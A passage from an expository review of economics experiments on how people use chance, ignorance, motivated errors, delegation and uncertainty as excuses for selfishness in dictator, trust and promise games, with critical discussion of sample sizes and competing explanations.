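With p at 0.75 and s at 48 per cent, a $1 payment had a 24 per cent probability of being the dictator's choice, so the recipient should have thought the dictator was probably innocent. If 48 per cent of dictators had chosen $1 when p was only 0.25, the probability would have been 74 per cent. In the timer experiment it was 77 per cent, so dictators there had much weaker cover. In the model, each additional dictator who chooses $1 makes a $1 payment look a little worse for the others, which limits hiding.

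Naming $1 in the rules may also have suggested that amount to people. Andreoni and Bernheim checked this by comparing the two groups when nature never intervened, and the difference was small enough to be chance. They could not rule out that $1 became more suggestive as nature gave it more often. But nature gave $19 just as often, and only one dictator ever gave that amount. She explained afterwards that she was alternating between the two amounts to give herself and her partner equal chances, so she was following an unusual idea of fairness rather than using chance as an excuse.

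Dictators who saw four versions in one session may also have guessed what the study was about, which could exaggerate their response to p. Announcing the names and outcomes probably exaggerated it too, but this was deliberate, because the experiment was designed to test a theory about audiences. We should not expect an effect of the same size when nobody is watching.

### How many people use the cover

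Even when nature intervened three times in four, 10 of the 29 dictators in the table still split the money equally. Some people therefore took the opportunity while others ignored it, a difference that the average change doesn't show. The timer experiment can't distinguish the two groups because its baseline and timer dictators were different people.

*Wigglers and the Willing*, a preprint on concerns about inequality, compares each participant's choices across three kinds of decision. Participants divided money between themselves and another person, between two other people, and between themselves and another person with plausible deniability. Each kind produced a score, and more self-interested choices raised it. A participant whose score rises when deniability is available is using it as cover. A participant who scores higher when their own money is at stake than when they divide money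 between two other people is giving up some principle for gain. The researchers ran the experiment with 376 people in Colombia and 274 in the United States, then repeated a version of it with 288 and 353 more.

A sizeable minority of participants used the cover. They gained little money by it, especially in the United States. About a third of participants had the same score in all three kinds of decision. The preprint describes this pattern as deontological, meaning that these people apparently followed a fixed rule about what is fair, regardless of who benefited or who could see. They kept to it even when unrelated tasks separated the decisions, so they were probably not just trying to look consistent.

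Only 8 per cent of participants showed the full pattern one might expect of a typical person, with the lowest score for strangers, a higher one for oneself and the highest under cover. A theory fitted to the average participant would therefore describe very few people. The classification has two more groups. People in one have genuine social preferences, and presumably weigh their own gain against the other person's in the same way whether or not anyone could blame them. People in the other pose as rule-followers, presumably by treating themselves no better than strangers in the open and then taking more when they have deniability.

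The finding that cover users are a minority fits the older experiments reasonably well. The share of Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators who gave $1 rose by 45 percentage points, and the share who split equally fell by 35, both large changes but under 50 points. The small sums are harder to reconcile with those experiments, since a dictator who gave $1 instead of $10 gained $9. The design may explain part of the difference. In Wisconsin, the only gift that looked like an accident was $1, so a dictator who wanted to hide had to keep nearly everything. People may prefer to take only a little extra under cover when they can.

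The sizes accidents can take therefore affect how people exploit them. If accidents always wipe out the whole contribution, a player can hide only by contributing nothing, which is a big step for someone who would ordinarily contribute half. If accidents come in all sizes, the same player can hold back slightly and still blame chance.

Arroyos-Calvera and Sofianos (2026), in *The Limits of Moral Wiggle Room*, study plausible deniability in public good games, where several people each decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits all of them. They point out that uncertainty might change contributions for two reasons. A rational person may respond to the chance that the money will do less good, as when a government wastes it. Another person may contribute less because nobody can be sure who held back. The dictator experiments avoid this ambiguity because a dictator's gift always arrives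 in full when the dictator's choice counts.

### Hiding who acted and hiding why

By June 2024, more than 1,800 papers had used the phrase "moral wiggle room". Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that nobody had set out the idea as a theory, and that researchers had come to use the phrase to mean different things.

Fahrenwaldt and colleagues mainly object that the original definition of wiggle room doesn't match the original explanation of its effect. Dana, Weber and Kuang defined wiggle room as a loss of transparency between what people do and what results. With the timer, the recipient sees the result but cannot tell who caused it. Yet in their 2007 paper, they partly attributed the extra selfishness to the norm of fairness feeling less binding in such situations. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues reply that being harder to hold responsible doesn't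 change what is fair. A shoplifter is less likely to get into trouble in a shop without cameras, but the rule against stealing is the same.

They therefore propose defining wiggle room by intention, so that a situation contains it if the outcome of a self-serving choice gives others an unclear signal about whether the person meant to be selfish. Hiding who caused an outcome blurs the signal, because observers cannot judge the motive for an act if they don't know whether it took place. The motive can also be hidden when everyone can see who acted. Someone who takes the larger share without finding out how it affects the other person may pass for careless or incurious. In an experiment by Bartling and colleagues, third parties punished selfish choices less when the chooser had not looked up the consequences for the recipient, although they knew who had chosen.

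Dana, Weber and Kuang's timer and Andreoni and Bernheim's random draw both hide who acted. A better record of events could remedy this. If the recipient could see a log of when the computer cut in, the timer would not protect the dictator. But a log would not help when a dictator was seen to choose and offers an innocent reason.

Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also reject one of the 2007 paper's own treatments, in which several dictators chose at once and the recipient got the fair outcome if at least one chose it. An unfair outcome therefore proved that all of them had been unfair, so no one's choice was hidden. They suggest that any extra selfishness came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave it to somebody else to act. Some of the studies used to judge how strong the effect of cover is may therefore measure something else.

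Another objection is that no result could count against the original account, because it offered excuses, justifications and weaker norms as more or less interchangeable explanations and allowed that there might be others. The replacement theory has three explanations for why people are more selfish under cover. Most importantly, they expect selfishness to damage their reputation less. They also think that others find it more acceptable, and they expect to feel less guilty. If selfishness rises under cover and none of these beliefs changes, the theory is wrong. It also predicts that cover affects people most if they care a lot about their reputation and are neither very generous nor very selfish, since very generous people don't want to use cover and very selfish people don't need it.

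That prediction is reasonable, and it is compatible with the data from Colombia and the United States, where a large group does not respond at all. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues present the theory as a proposal that still needs testing, and they leave open whether reputation or self-image matters more. The 7 dictators who let the clock run out are hard to explain if reputation matters more, since waiting gained them nothing with the recipient. They may have been thinking of an experimenter who could see who had waited, but a sample of 7 is too small to settle the question.

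Cover may reduce the reward for being fair as well as the penalty for being unfair. A recipient who gets 5 in the timer game can't be sure that the dictator was kind. A dictator who is fair partly to be thanked loses that reason, and may become less fair without looking for an excuse.

### What is missing without retaliation

The recipients in these games could not reply, so the experiments measure how far people will go to avoid a bad opinion. In a repeated game, cover also protects a defector from losing the partner's cooperation, which may matter far more to the defector than an opinion. People might therefore hide more in repeated games. But the partner's future cooperation is also a reason not to defect, and it may outweigh the temptation. Dictator games cannot establish which effect is larger, because they leave out both. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues accordingly limit their theory to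 one-way decisions in which neither side has to think strategically about the other.

The recipients also did not choose to be lenient. They lost money to dictators who hid behind chance, but they had no way to prevent it, so leniency did not cause the loss. A test of whether forgiving partners get exploited needs a partner who could have retaliated and chose not to.

Andreoni and Bernheim's participants also saw only one outcome from each dictator, though they knew the exact odds of an accident. A dictator who gave $1 could therefore be sure that nobody would count how often it happened. In a long relationship, the partner can keep count, but the true accident rate is often in dispute.

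Van der Weele and colleagues list several changes to the dictator game that reduce generosity without involving chance. Dictators give almost nothing when they have earned the money by answering quiz questions, and they give much less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. In one study, the proportion of dictators who shared fell from 61 to 23 per cent when they could pay a small fee to leave the game. Andreoni and Bernheim's model can explain why people would pay to leave quietly, since this avoids the bad impression that a selfish division would make. But if small changes to the rules can change behaviour this much, the effect of cover in a dictator game may be a poor guide to its effect on people with firmer commitments.

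Dictators in these experiments have promised the recipient nothing, and the money they divide came from the experimenters. A dictator who gives $1 and lets chance take the blame has been ungenerous, but has not broken an agreement or let down someone who relied on them. Guilt about breaking a promise might restrain some of the people who hid behind chance in these experiments. Others might find it easier to cheat a rival who has also promised restraint than a stranger who has done nothing, particularly if they already suspect the rival of cheating.

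## Excuses people make for themselves

Dictators who let recipients blame chance could hope to protect the recipients' opinion of them. People can also excuse a selfish choice to themselves, even when no accident has happened and nobody is watching. They may decide that a gift would probably do no good, avoid finding out who will lose from their choice, make arithmetic mistakes in their own favour, or leave the decision to someone else.

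People also dislike risk, miss information, make mistakes and hire agents when they aren't looking for an excuse, and some would keep the money with or without one. To detect excuse-seeking, an experimenter has to compare behaviour in two situations that differ only in whether an excuse would be useful.

### Risk

A donor who gives less because the money might be wasted may simply dislike risk. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had 100 Stanford undergraduates put a value on the same risks twice, once when their own money competed with a charity's and once when it did not.

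Each student first made 16 choices between $10 for themselves and a payment to the American Red Cross that rose from nothing to $30. The payment at which they switched, X, was worth about as much to them as $10 of their own. Among the 57 students whose choices gave a usable X, the median was $16.

The students then valued lotteries that paid out with some probability and otherwise paid nothing. Some lotteries paid X to the Red Cross, and others paid $10 to the student. For each lottery, the student chose repeatedly between the lottery and a certain sum that rose each time, and the sum at which they switched showed what the lottery was worth to them. When the lottery and the certain sum both went to the student, or both to the Red Cross, the student had nothing to gain by exaggerating the risk. When one went to the student and the other to the Red Cross, the student had to choose between their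 own money and the charity's.

When their own money was not in conflict with the charity's, students treated the two kinds of lottery almost identically. A 5 per cent risk that the charity would get nothing lowered the value they placed on its lottery by 8 per cent, but by 32 per cent when the alternative was money for themselves. Students also became more tolerant of risk in their own lottery when the alternative was a certain gift to the Red Cross. Across all the probabilities, they valued their own lotteries about 5 percentage points higher under conflict, and the charity's about 10 points lower.

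General risk aversion cannot explain this, because the same students were less averse to the same risk when they had nothing to gain. Distrust of the Red Cross or the experimenter might make a charity's lottery less attractive, but Exley points out that it would not make students more tolerant of risk to their own payments. Confusion seems a minor factor, since students switched back and forth in fewer than 1 per cent of these lists.

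A change in generosity is harder to rule out. Suppose students became a little less generous after the first list, so that $16 for the Red Cross was worth $8 to them instead of $10. The table compares the effect this would have on a student whose X was $16 with values calculated from Exley's averages.

| Lottery | Alternative | Expected from risk alone | Observed | Expected if generosity fell by a fifth |
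|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of $16 for the Red Cross | money for the student | $9.20 | $6.80 | $7.36 |
| 50% chance of $16 for the Red Cross | money for the student | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| 50% chance of $10 for the student | money for the Red Cross | $8 | $9.60 | $10 |

The last two columns are close. The choice of sample is also a reason to expect such a fall. The main analysis leaves out 42 students who would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation. Some of the remaining students had probably been more generous than usual on the first list, and would be less generous on later ones even without an excuse.

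Exley finds larger effects when the 42 students are included, with X set at $30, and suggests that the most selfish people may also seek excuses the most. But these students valued $30 for the Red Cross at less than $10, so their valuations would move in the same direction even if they never used risk as an excuse.

Another of Exley's results counts against this account. At 5 per cent risk, 42 per cent of students valued the charity's lottery below their own when they valued both in money for themselves, but not when they valued both in money for the charity. Someone who had merely become less generous would prefer their own lottery by either measure. Ties count towards the 42 per cent, and the lists moved in coarse steps, so rounding may explain some of these reversals. Excuse-seeking probably explains part of the gap, but the average drop of 32 per cent does not isolate its effect.

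The choices were anonymous and the odds were printed on the page, so students had hardly anyone else to fool, which suggests that their excuses protected their self-image. But a few students gave up $10 for themselves so that the Red Cross would get $6, although they could have taken the $10 and donated $6 of it later. Exley suggests that they may have wanted to look generous to the experimenter.

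In a second study, students made the same choices with another participant in place of the Red Cross. The pattern was at least as strong among the 29 students in the main analysis, so it isn't limited to charities. But the second study used the same first list and exclusions, so it does not settle whether generosity had fallen.

### Ignorance

Dana, Weber and Kuang's hidden-information treatment had two equally likely versions. One was the choice from their timer experiment, in which option A paid the dictator 6 and the recipient 1, and option B paid both 5. In the other, the recipient's two payoffs were swapped, so A was better for both players. The dictator could click a button to see which version applied.

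A dictator who does not look gives the recipient 3 points on average, whichever option the dictator picks. One who looks, and takes the fair option when interests conflict, always gives the recipient 5 and earns 5.5 on average. Looking and acting fairly raises the recipient's average by 2 points and lowers the dictator's by only half a point.

Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* repeated the test because people might have had other reasons for not clicking. Clicking took effort and delayed the payoff. People also tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act (omission bias), and staying ignorant required no action.

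Larson and Capra gave each dictator two folders, one marked to reveal the other player's payoffs and one marked not to, so either choice took one action and the same amount of time. The folders held envelopes of cash. Dictators took their own share and dropped the rest into a box in private, so the experimenters never learned who had chosen what.

The table gives the share of dictators who took the selfish option when interests conflicted.

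| | Original experiment | Double-blind repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators who knew the recipient's payoff from the start | 26% | 22% |
| Dictators who could choose whether to look | 63% | 78% |
| – those who did not look | 100% | 100% |
| – those who looked | 25% | 60% |

The repeat reproduced the main result with only 54 participants, half of them recipients. The percentages match 2 selfish dictators out of 9 when the payoffs were visible and 7 out of 9 when they were hidden. A one-sided test on those numbers gives the published p-value of 0.028, while a two-sided test gives 0.057. The 60 per cent in the bottom row is 3 people out of 5. The repeat makes it less likely that laziness about clicking explains the original result, but it adds little precision.

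Some of the dictators who didn't look would have been selfish anyway. In the original experiment, about a quarter chose the selfish option when they knew its effect, so hiding the payoffs raised that share by about 37 percentage points. As with the timer, though, different people played the two treatments, so the results don't show whose behaviour changed.

Exley could identify the students who used ignorance as an excuse, because the same 100 students also played a version of this game with the Red Cross as recipient. They chose first with the payoffs hidden, though they could look, and then with the payoffs shown. In the second choice, 44 per cent were selfish. Another 35 per cent chose fairly and had also looked at the payoffs in the first choice. One student fitted no group. The remaining 20 per cent chose fairly when they knew the consequences, but had earlier declined to look and taken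 the larger payment. Only this fifth were clearly using ignorance as an excuse. The order of the choices may have affected the split, since someone who has just taken the selfish option without looking might try to make amends.

These students were also more likely to use risk as an excuse. They valued the charity's lotteries about 15 points lower when their own money was at stake, while the students who looked and chose fairly valued them about 6 points lower. This supports Exley's reading of the lottery results, though people with only a weak wish to give might also do both.

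Confusion played some part in the original experiment. Spiekermann's figures, which cover both versions, imply that 14 per cent of the dictators who didn't look took option B, giving up a point with no expected benefit to anyone. Of those who looked and found that the same option was better for both players, 10 per cent still chose the other one. But such mistakes reduce the share choosing A, so they cannot explain why more dictators chose it when the payoffs were hidden.

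Dictators did not need to stay ignorant to protect their social image. Hua (2025) notes in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* that dictators in the standard game are told that nobody will observe whether they looked. A dictator who cared only about the recipient's opinion could therefore look and take the selfish option, and a recipient who got 1 still could not be sure that the dictator knew. Larson and Capra suggest that this may be why some of the dictators who looked were still selfish. Dictators who preferred not to know did not look any better to the recipient, so self-image is the better explanation for them.

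The strongest objection, raised by Spiekermann and Arne Weiss, is that some people sincerely believe fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are sure it will help. The payoffs fit this belief, since a dictator who hasn't looked does the recipient no harm on average by taking A. Spiekermann still argues that people are obliged to find out the facts when doing so is easy and would let them act better, and here it took one click. Someone could reply that nobody has to go looking for duties. The disagreement is then about whether staying ignorant itself breaches a duty, which the payoffs cannot settle.

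Some people may also fail to look because they give it little thought. Hua compared two studies and found that 62 per cent of people stayed ignorant normally, but only 32 per cent did when they had first guessed how many others would look. The comparison was exploratory, and the studies may have differed in other ways. Hua planned in 2025 to test the effect with random assignment and an unrelated guessing question for comparison. If the effect is real, many people who avoid information are not firmly committed to avoiding it.

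An agreement can remove this excuse more easily than it can remove chance. If Bill and Rose agree that each must check whether the other's cap arrived, Bill can no longer avoid the bad news by not asking.

### Error

A mistake in one's own favour is an especially convenient excuse because honest people make mistakes too. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2024) looked for such mistakes in three sets of experiments with 5,432 participants, using a simple task that left little room for error and more complicated ones where people often go wrong.

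Even a simple addition task can give people an excuse to be selfish. If a form lists a charity's payment as 5 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 6 dollars, anyone can work out that the total is 15. But a person who would rather keep the money might glance at the zeros, feel that the payment is small and not bother to add. Exley and Kessler found that people made addition errors when the errors could help justify a selfish choice, but not when they had no selfish motive.

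Difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain that contrast, since it would affect people whether or not they had something to gain. Plain selfishness is also an unlikely explanation, because someone who will keep the money whatever the charity gets has no reason to add up the numbers, but will make the same choice when the total is plain. A change in choices has to come from people who would give if they could not overlook the total.

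The complicated tasks involved correlation neglect and anchoring. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping information as independent, as when someone takes two newspaper reports for separate confirmation although both quote the same witness. Anchoring means letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate, as when a high asking price makes a house seem more valuable. Exley and Kessler found that selfish motives could make either error worse or better. People seem to think more carefully when the correct answer favours them. This is better evidence of a selfish motive than a general increase in errors would be, because distraction or fatigue might also increase errors but would not usually reduce them when accuracy benefits the person.

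Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reran the original code on the original data and reproduced every published result exactly. They could not fully test whether the results depended on particular choices in the analysis, because the shared code was poorly explained and the files lacked essential data on individual participants. They reported no sign that the results are wrong, but they did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

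Someone who knows that the total is 15 and pretends otherwise can fool only other people, while someone who never adds up the numbers can also go on thinking of themselves as fair. Choices alone don't show whether the mistake is sincere, and many people may be somewhere in between, having noticed that the sum might be worth checking again.

A sincere motivated error falls between an accident and a deliberate defection. Suppose Bill keeps the accounts for his exchanges with Rose and miscounts in his own favour. He didn't choose the wrong number, but he would have checked it if it had left him a cap short. If Rose asks whether he lied, he can honestly say no.

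Rose can still check whom the mistakes favoured. Careless bookkeeping errors should help each side about equally often, unless something in the task makes errors in one direction more likely. If Bill has made 20 errors, chance alone would make 15 or more of them favour him about 2 per cent of the time. Unlike the test for accidental defections, this one works even if Rose does not know how often honest people make mistakes. But she has to notice the errors that favoured her, and she may have her own reasons to miss them.

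### Delegation

People can also hire someone to be selfish for them. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2007), in *Self-interest through agency*, tested this with a 12-round dictator game. Each round, the dictator had $10 to divide with a recipient drawn at random. In the baseline, dictators decided for themselves. In the other conditions, three agents competed to decide for six dictators, who could keep their agent or switch after each round.

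An agent earned 20 cents for each dictator who hired them and lost 10 cents for each who did not, however the agent divided the money. Dictators could only stay with an agent or leave, not give instructions, so agents had to work out what pleased them.

During the first four rounds, agents gave recipients an average of $2.29, about the same as the $2.20 that baseline dictators gave. In rounds 5 to 8, agents gave $1.11 on average, while baseline dictators gave $2.32. By the fifth round, the median gift through an agent had fallen to 10 cents or less, while the baseline median stayed around $1.50.

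The dictators caused this by their choice of agents. They rehired an agent 93 per cent of the time after the agent gave nothing, but only 39 per cent of the time after the agent gave $5. In two of the seven sessions where dictators used agents throughout, the agents were more generous and less predictable. Dictators in those two sessions switched agents more often and had trouble finding a reliably selfish one, so recipients received more.

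Participants then answered a questionnaire on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Baseline dictators averaged 0.73 on feeling responsible for what recipients got, while dictators with agents averaged −0.13. Dictators with agents also thought their decisions had been fairer, although their recipients got less and felt worse treated. Hamman and colleagues had predicted that agents would deny responsibility too, but agents averaged 0.69, almost the same as baseline dictators. Responsibility seems to have moved from the dictators to the agents more than it disappeared.

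These answers suggest that delegation protects self-image, but some dictators may have been trying to look good to the researchers, who read the questionnaire. Delegation could also protect social image, because a recipient who got nothing could blame the agent and did not know how many generous agents the dictator had already dropped.

Perhaps these dictators were selfish anyway and their agents only carried out their wishes. In one condition, dictators could take the decision back in the final four rounds. About 60 per cent did, and in each of those rounds they gave between 8 and 19 cents on average, compared with about $2 in the baseline.

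Hamman and colleagues offer two explanations. Those who took the decision back may never have minded being selfish, while those who kept an agent may have been people who would have felt obliged to share. Alternatively, eight rounds of watching agents give almost nothing may have dulled everyone's concern for recipients or taught them that small gifts were normal. They say their data cannot distinguish between the two.

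In rounds 5 to 8, baseline dictators gave less than $1 only 38 per cent of the time. If using agents had merely sorted people by type, roughly that share should have been willing to give almost nothing in person, but the actual share was about 60 per cent. The gap could be chance, with only 30 dictators in this condition and 40 in the baseline, but it suggests that using agents made some people more selfish. If so, delegation did more than give dictators an excuse, because its effect lasted after they had stopped using agents.

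The experiment may even understate how well this works. Each dictator had only three agents to choose from and saw only the decisions of those they had hired. Hamman and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory can usually choose among many agents with established reputations. They also note that they tested only one kind of contract, so the effect might come from using an agent at all, from uncertainty about what the agent would do, or from competition between agents.

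As a remedy, Hamman and colleagues suggest requiring the principal to review the agent's decision and either override or certify it, though they did not test this. They compare this requirement with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal and which makes chief executives personally vouch for their companies' accounts.

Rose could get similar evidence without a signature if she could see whom Bill hires. Suppose a cousin posts the caps for him and keeps losing them. Any one loss may be the cousin's fault, but Bill decides whether the cousin keeps the job. If he dismisses helpers who deliver on time and keeps the one who doesn't, his hiring shows that he wants caps to go missing, even though he has never held one back himself.

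## When the partner has already shown trust

The dictators and donors in these experiments owed the other person nothing. Suppose instead that Rose posts her cap first, and Bill, who now has both caps, decides whether to post his. If he keeps both, he takes advantage of someone who relied on him. Economists study this situation with the trust game. One player, the truster, can pass money to another, the trustee, and the experimenters multiply the amount passed. The trustee then decides whether to send any back.

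### The timer in a trust game

Van der Weele and colleagues expected trustees to resist the excuse that had made dictators more selfish. They argued that a dictator knows nothing about the recipient, whereas people usually know how a partner has treated them and respond in kind, a habit economists call reciprocity.

The experiment included 256 people in Frankfurt, half of whom played with the timer. In the trust game, both players started with 20 tokens, each worth 15 cents. The truster could send 0, 10 or 20 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. The trustee could keep everything or return two thirds of the tripled amount. A trustee who received 60 tokens could keep them all and end with 80, leaving the truster with nothing, or return 40, leaving both players with 40.

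The same people also played the moonlighting game, a reversed trust game in which the first player could take 10 or 20 tokens from the second. The second player could then pay 5 or 10 tokens to destroy 15 or 30 of the first player's. Reciprocity in this game means paying to punish a theft.

The timer, which worked as it had for the dictators and ran out after about four seconds, made no detectable difference in either game. Regner reports in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* that 62.5 per cent of trustees were selfish without it and 60.9 per cent with it. Trusters sent about as much in both versions, so they evidently did not expect the timer to encourage betrayal. The computer made only 2 of the 256 decisions, so trustees don't seem to have let the timer run out to avoid choosing, as some dictators may have done.

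Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is a more stable disposition than generosity towards strangers. In the 2014 journal version, they add that concern for one's image is probably not a key driver of reciprocal behaviour.

With 64 trustees in each group, the data are compatible with the timer having raised selfishness by up to about 15 percentage points or lowered it by up to about 18. This range excludes an effect as large as the dictators' rise from 26 to 55 per cent, but it includes a rise of 10 points, which would matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether to trust.

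The punishment result is less relevant to excuses. A player who lets a theft go saves money and spares the thief, so they have nothing to hide from the thief. If the timer gave any players in this game an excuse, it was those who punished.

The timer also gave trustees little cover in practice. The computer hardly ever cut in, so a truster who got nothing back and knew the results could have been at least 97 per cent sure that the trustee was responsible, compared with 77 per cent in the dictator experiment. Nobody knew the results while playing, but trustees who meant to decide promptly may have assumed that everyone else would too.

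### When being fair is cheap

Regner's trust game kept the payoffs of the original dictator game. The truster could end the game at once with 2 each, or let the trustee choose between 5 each and a split that gave the trustee 6 and the truster 1. In one version, the trustee faced the same timer as in Frankfurt. In another, the computer overrode half of the trustees' decisions and picked one of the two splits at random, so a truster could get 1 by accident in a quarter of games. After one round, the players swapped roles and played again.

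| Trustees who chose selfishly | First round | Second round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 1 of 16 (6%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) |
| Timer, leaving out those it cut off | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Random override | 6 of 16 (38%) | 1 of 16 (6%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |

In another version, two trustees shared the decision, and selfishness rose to 45 per cent. As when several dictators choose at once, though, this let the trustees share responsibility rather than hide behind chance.

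Regner relies on the first round because playing once may have changed how people chose the second time. That is a fair reason, but the first-round result depends heavily on the fact that only one trustee in the group without cover was selfish. If three had been, as in the second round, the difference between that group and the timer group would not have been statistically significant. Over both rounds, the timer's effect remains significant and the override's does not. This is odd if trustees calculate how well chance hides them, because the override hid them better. Over both rounds, the trustee had chosen about 30 per cent of the payoffs of 1 in the override version and about 72 per cent in the timer version.

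The computer cut off 10 of the 48 trustees who faced the timer. Even counting all ten as fair, 27 per cent of trustees with the timer chose selfishly, compared with 12.5 per cent of those without cover.

Regner also ran the dictator game for comparison. When nothing was hidden, 5 of 15 dictators were selfish in the first round, compared with 1 of 16 trustees. Being trusted therefore seems to have made people fairer when nothing was hidden, but it didn't stop them from using an excuse.

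The Frankfurt and Jena experiments used the same timer but led to opposite conclusions. In both, trustees decided before they knew what the truster had done, which may have weakened the feeling of having been trusted but cannot explain the disagreement. The games differed greatly in how much trustees had to give up to be fair.

| | Frankfurt (van der Weele and colleagues) | Jena (Regner) |
|---|---|---|
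| What the truster risked | 10 or 20 of 20 tokens | 1 of 2 |
| What a fair trustee gave up | 20 of 50 tokens, or 40 of 80 | 1 of 6 |
| Truster's gain for each unit given up | 1 | 4 |
| Selfish trustees without cover | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Selfish trustees with the timer | 60.9% | 34% |
| Decisions the computer made | 2 of 256, in both games | 10 of 48 |

Regner explains the Frankfurt result as a ceiling effect. In the other experiments he surveys, at most 35 per cent of people were selfish without cover, and between 59 and 78 per cent were selfish with it. Frankfurt trustees had already reached that higher range without an excuse, so those who still returned money may have been people who would always do so. This assumes the share of such people is similar everywhere, which Regner cannot show. But the prices in the table make his explanation plausible. A trustee who returned money in Frankfurt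 gave up 3 or 6 euros, and the truster gained no more than the trustee lost. People who care only mildly about fairness would have kept the money openly. In Jena, the same people could afford to be fair, and they are the ones an excuse is most likely to sway.

The two experiments' results also conflict less than their conclusions. Over both rounds in Jena, the timer raised selfishness by about 22 points, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 40. A rise of roughly 10 points would fit both experiments. If so, reciprocity weakens the timer's effect but doesn't eliminate it.

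### Repayments that may fail

Regner compared different people, so the comparison does not show who changed their behaviour. In *Actions and the self*, Regner and Matthey (2017) observed the same trustees with and without an excuse for returning less. Each of 128 students had 10 euros and could send some or all of it to a partner, who received three times the amount. As trustees, the students wrote down how much they would return for each sum they might receive. They did this first for a return that was certain to arrive, then for returns with a 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of failing. Half of the sessions also included a 50 per cent chance. If a return failed, the trustee kept the money, and the truster saw only the outcome.

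A higher risk that a return will fail gives the trustee no ordinary reason to offer less. The trustee keeps any return that fails, so each euro offered costs the trustee, on average, exactly what the truster gains, whatever the risk. A trustee who wants the truster to receive a particular amount on average should offer more when the risk is higher.

Of the 117 trustees who returned something when it was certain to arrive, 41 offered less when it might fail, 55 offered the same and 21 offered more. The changes were mostly small. The average return across everyone was roughly 6.70 euros when it was certain to arrive, and it fell by about 25 cents at a 10 per cent risk, 40 cents at 20 per cent and 67 cents at 50 per cent. When the truster had sent 10 euros and the return was certain to arrive, the 41 who offered less under risk most often gave back half of the 30 euros they had received. Far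 fewer of them did so once there was a risk.

Some of the trustees who offered less offered nothing, but most only reduced the amount. A failed return left the truster with nothing back, so only a trustee who returned nothing could blame chance. One who offered 12 euros instead of 15 was visibly less generous if the money arrived. This suggests that most were justifying the lower offer to themselves more than to the truster. Perhaps they felt that a payment that might never arrive mattered less.

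The 21 who offered more may have wanted to make up for the risk. Regner and Matthey suggest another motive, which they call identity management. A generous offer lets people think of themselves as generous, and it costs less on average when the return might fail. Both motives raise offers, while excuse-seeking lowers them, so the small average change combines larger increases and decreases.

After the trustees had made all their choices, the experimenters let them pick which level of risk would apply. Of the 55 who had offered the same amount throughout, 22 picked a version in which the return might fail. Of the 41 who had offered less, 25 picked a version that favoured themselves. Regner and Matthey conclude that these 47 of 117 reciprocators, or 40 per cent, exploited the uncertainty.

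That figure may be too high, because someone who picked at random among three versions would choose a risky one two times in three. Regner and Matthey allow for a quarter of the 55 choosing a risky version by chance, and 22 is significantly more than that, but the quarter is an assumption. On the other hand, trustees could see their earlier answers on the screen while they chose, and everyone also played as a truster, both of which probably made it harder to take advantage without noticing.

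### Promises that nobody can check

The trustees in these games had promised nothing, but Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, let some trustees make promises in a game where a broken promise could look like bad luck. If the truster stayed out, both players got 5 dollars. If the truster took part, the trustee could take 14 dollars and leave the truster with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die. The truster then got 12 dollars unless the die came up 1, which left the truster with nothing.

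A truster who received nothing therefore could not tell a selfish partner from an unlucky one, and the experimenters never said which it was. They even rolled a die for the trustees who had chosen not to roll, so that nobody in the room could identify them.

In some sessions, the trustee could first send the truster a handwritten message saying anything they liked. In others, both players got 7 dollars if the truster stayed out, which made taking part less attractive.

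| Trustees who chose to roll | No messages | Messages from the trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays 5 dollars each | 20 of 45 (44%) | 28 of 42 (67%) |
| Staying out pays 7 dollars each | 12 of 48 (25%) | 24 of 49 (49%) |

Trusters also took part more often when the trustee wrote a message, in 74 per cent of cases against 56 per cent without messages in the first game, and 47 against 23 in the second. When the truster wrote the message instead, 39 per cent of trustees rolled, no more than with no messages.

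Charness and Dufwenberg classified the messages by whether they stated an intention to roll. Of the 48 trustees who made such a promise, 38 rolled, compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise. Honest people may be more willing to promise, which would produce a gap even if promises had no influence. But that alone would not raise the overall share of trustees who rolled, which rose by more than 20 points in both games once they could write. Trustees who made no promise also rolled about as often as those who could not write, whereas they would have rolled less often if promising had only separated out the more honest people.

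Charness and Dufwenberg explain the promises' effect by guilt aversion, which means that people dislike letting others down and feel worse the more the other person expected. Let τ be the trustee's estimate of how likely the truster thinks a roll is. A roll is worth 10 dollars to the truster on average (5/6 of 12), so the trustee believes that the truster expects 10τ dollars. If the trustee does not roll, the truster gets nothing, and the trustee feels guilt worth γ × 10τ, where γ is that person's sensitivity. Rolling is the better choice when

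14 − 10γτ < 10, which means γτ > 0.4

The experimenters paid trustees to guess how much rolling trusters had expected. In the 5-dollar game with messages, trustees who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average, and those who didn't guessed 45 per cent. A trustee with a γ of 0.7 would roll at the higher figure but not at the lower one. On this account, a promise works by raising what the trustee thinks the truster expects. Chance cannot weaken that motive, because the trustee knows whether they let the truster down even if the truster never finds out.

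The guesses are consistent with guilt aversion but do not prove it. Charness and Dufwenberg asked for them after the trustees had chosen, and they acknowledge that trustees who rolled might assume that trusters had expected it. People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this explanation, partly because trustees with the same guess rolled about equally often whether they or the truster had written the message.

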